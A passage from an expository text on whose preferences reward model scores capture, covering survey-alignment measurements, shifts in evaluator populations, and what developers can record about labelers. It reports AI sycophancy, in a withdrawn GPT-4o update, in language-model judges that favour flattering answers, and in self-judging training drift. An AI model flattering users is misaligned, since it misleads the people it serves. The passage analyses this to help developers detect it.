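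### Measuring whose opinions a reward model matches

With real reward models, a developer may not know whether the scores resemble P's responses or Q's. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the answers that different groups of people gave to survey questions. The main source, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center in the United States, with results for 60 groups defined by features such as age, income, religion and politics. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages. With two answers, the conversion is the Bradley-Terry formula. The measure of agreement between a model and a group is

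alignment = 1 − (distance between their percentages) / (largest possible distance),

averaged over the questions. It runs from 0 to 1.

For example, a model that scores the blunt answer 0.85 points higher has percentages of 70 and 30. Its alignment with P is 1. To turn its percentages into Q's, we would have to move 40 percentage points from the blunt answer to the other, so its alignment with Q is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Tripling all its scores would change its percentages to about 93 and 7 and lower its alignment to about 0.77 with P and 0.37 with Q, although its ranking of the answers would stay the same.

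This makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, and Elle puts more weight on which groups a model matches better than others. On PRISM, the collection of people's choices between chatbot responses, overall alignment ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models and depended more on the model than on the group. But on OpinionQA the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship.

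The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also agreed relatively well with people who earned under $30,000, and worse with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The survey comparison can't show whether the labelers came from the groups the models matched best, because the base model also affects the scores. The measure may also explain part of the pattern. A model that gave both answers 50% would have an alignment of 0.95 with a group split 55 to 45, but 0.60 with a group split 90 to 10. Models with weak preferences would therefore seem to favor groups whose members disagree among themselves, and people with extreme political views may agree with each other more than most groups do.

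Elle also tested stereotypes, using questions such as who probably planted a bomb when the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The results differed widely between models. One reward model never gave its highest score to the option that the answer was unknown, while another tended to score that option highest. Two models scored stereotyped sentences higher than ones that contradicted the stereotype, but most of the others showed no clear difference.

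The developer might hope to adapt a reward model to Q by describing Q in the prompt, which would make the score behave non-rigidly. Elle tested three ways of doing this across 180 groups: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about group membership with its answer filled in. The effects on alignment were statistically detectable but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the added text. On stereotypes, the added text made two of the models more likely to favor the stereotyped sentence and one less likely.

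These scores therefore stayed much the same whichever group the prompt described, so a developer can't assume that adding a sentence about the users will make the score follow their preferences. This doesn't show that the rigid reading is correct, because someone who accepts the non-rigid reading can say that the scores are wrong for some groups. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, mainly used one question format and didn't train policies on the scores. Newer reward models, especially those that process written rubrics, may respond better to descriptions of the users. Survey answers are unlike the long responses that assistants usually write.

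### When the evaluators change

A developer can change the evaluators without meaning to. If a share q of the labels comes from Q and the rest from P, the blunt answer wins 0.7 − 0.4q of comparisons.

| Share of labels from Q | Blunt answer wins | Lead of the blunt answer in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

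No one in either group changes their mind from one row to the next. If more than half the labels come from Q, a policy trained on the score would learn to be deferential, and the people in P would notice that the assistant had started flattering them.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because the updated model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. This changed the evaluators, the conditions and the response in the dispositional schema. A paid evaluator compares two answers under written guidelines, while a user sees one answer in the middle of a conversation about their own concerns and rates it only if they choose to.

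On a non-rigid reading tied to users, the ratings arguably brought the reward closer to the right property, since they came from the people the assistant serves. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update fits better with a standard that an answer can fail even if users immediately approve of it. But that standard needn't be rigid. It might be what the same users would approve of after acting on the answers, which could also count against flattery. The episode therefore shows that a thumbs-up is a poor substitute for the property OpenAI wanted, but not which reading of "approve" is correct.

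AI evaluators can change the population more abruptly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found in 2025 that language model judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did. If a judge chose the flattering answer 80% of the time, a reward model trained on its choices would score that answer ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 points higher than the alternative. If people chose it half the time, a reward model trained on their choices would score the two answers equally. If we tied the intended property non-rigidly to whoever supplies the labels, replacing the people with the judge would make flattering answers better, which hardly any developer would accept. The non-rigid reading is much more plausible if the property depends on the people who use the answers.

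In DeepSeek's 2026 setup, the model under training also acts as the judge, so each update to the policy also changes the evaluator. If an update makes the model slightly more inclined toward flattery, it may then score flattery slightly higher. If what the score refers to is tied to the current judge, every score in this process could still be correct. A rubric and a small set of human annotations limit the drift only to the extent that the judge applies them the same way after each update. A rigid standard helps here because the developer can keep an early copy of the judge, or a set of human labels, and compare later verdicts with it. This would detect a change, though it couldn't show that the early copy was right.

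### What to record about a reward model

A weights file doesn't include who supplied the labels or what instructions they followed. Nobody can apply either reading to the score without that information, so the developer has to write it down. The table lists the entries the developer would need for the question-answering assistant.

| What to record | Example | What someone can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
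| Who judged | 40 contractors from two countries, hired through one agency, or the exact version of an AI judge | Whose responses the rigid reading concerns, and how they differ from the users |
| What they saw | Two answers side by side, with a reference book but not the rest of the conversation | Which errors the labels could not reflect |
| What they were told | The full guidelines or rubric, including the wording of the question | Whether the labels express preferences or judgments about accuracy |
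| When | The dates of each batch, and of any change to the guidelines or the judge | Which labels came before a change in the evaluators |
| For which uses | Factual questions from students, not medical advice | Which tasks give the score its function, and which users matter on the non-rigid reading |

The developer should keep these details for each batch, not just for the whole dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues could trace some of their models' errors to a second recruitment wave only because the dataset included details about the users. The developer should also keep individual votes. If a dataset stores only the majority's choice, a pair on which P and Q split evenly looks the same as a pair on which nearly everyone agreed.

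It also helps to set aside some pairs of answers and show them to every new group of evaluators. Suppose each group makes 200 independent judgments, and the share favoring the blunt answer falls from 70% to 60%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.7 percentage points. A fall of 3 points could therefore easily be chance, but a fall of 10 points is some evidence that the evaluators have changed, since the answers are the same.

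The entry on uses matters most when another team takes over the model. Suppose that team wants to use the score to choose between drafts of condolence letters. They would see in the record that the labels came from people judging factual answers for students, and that 70% of those people preferred the correction first. They would then know to ask bereaved readers before relying on the score.
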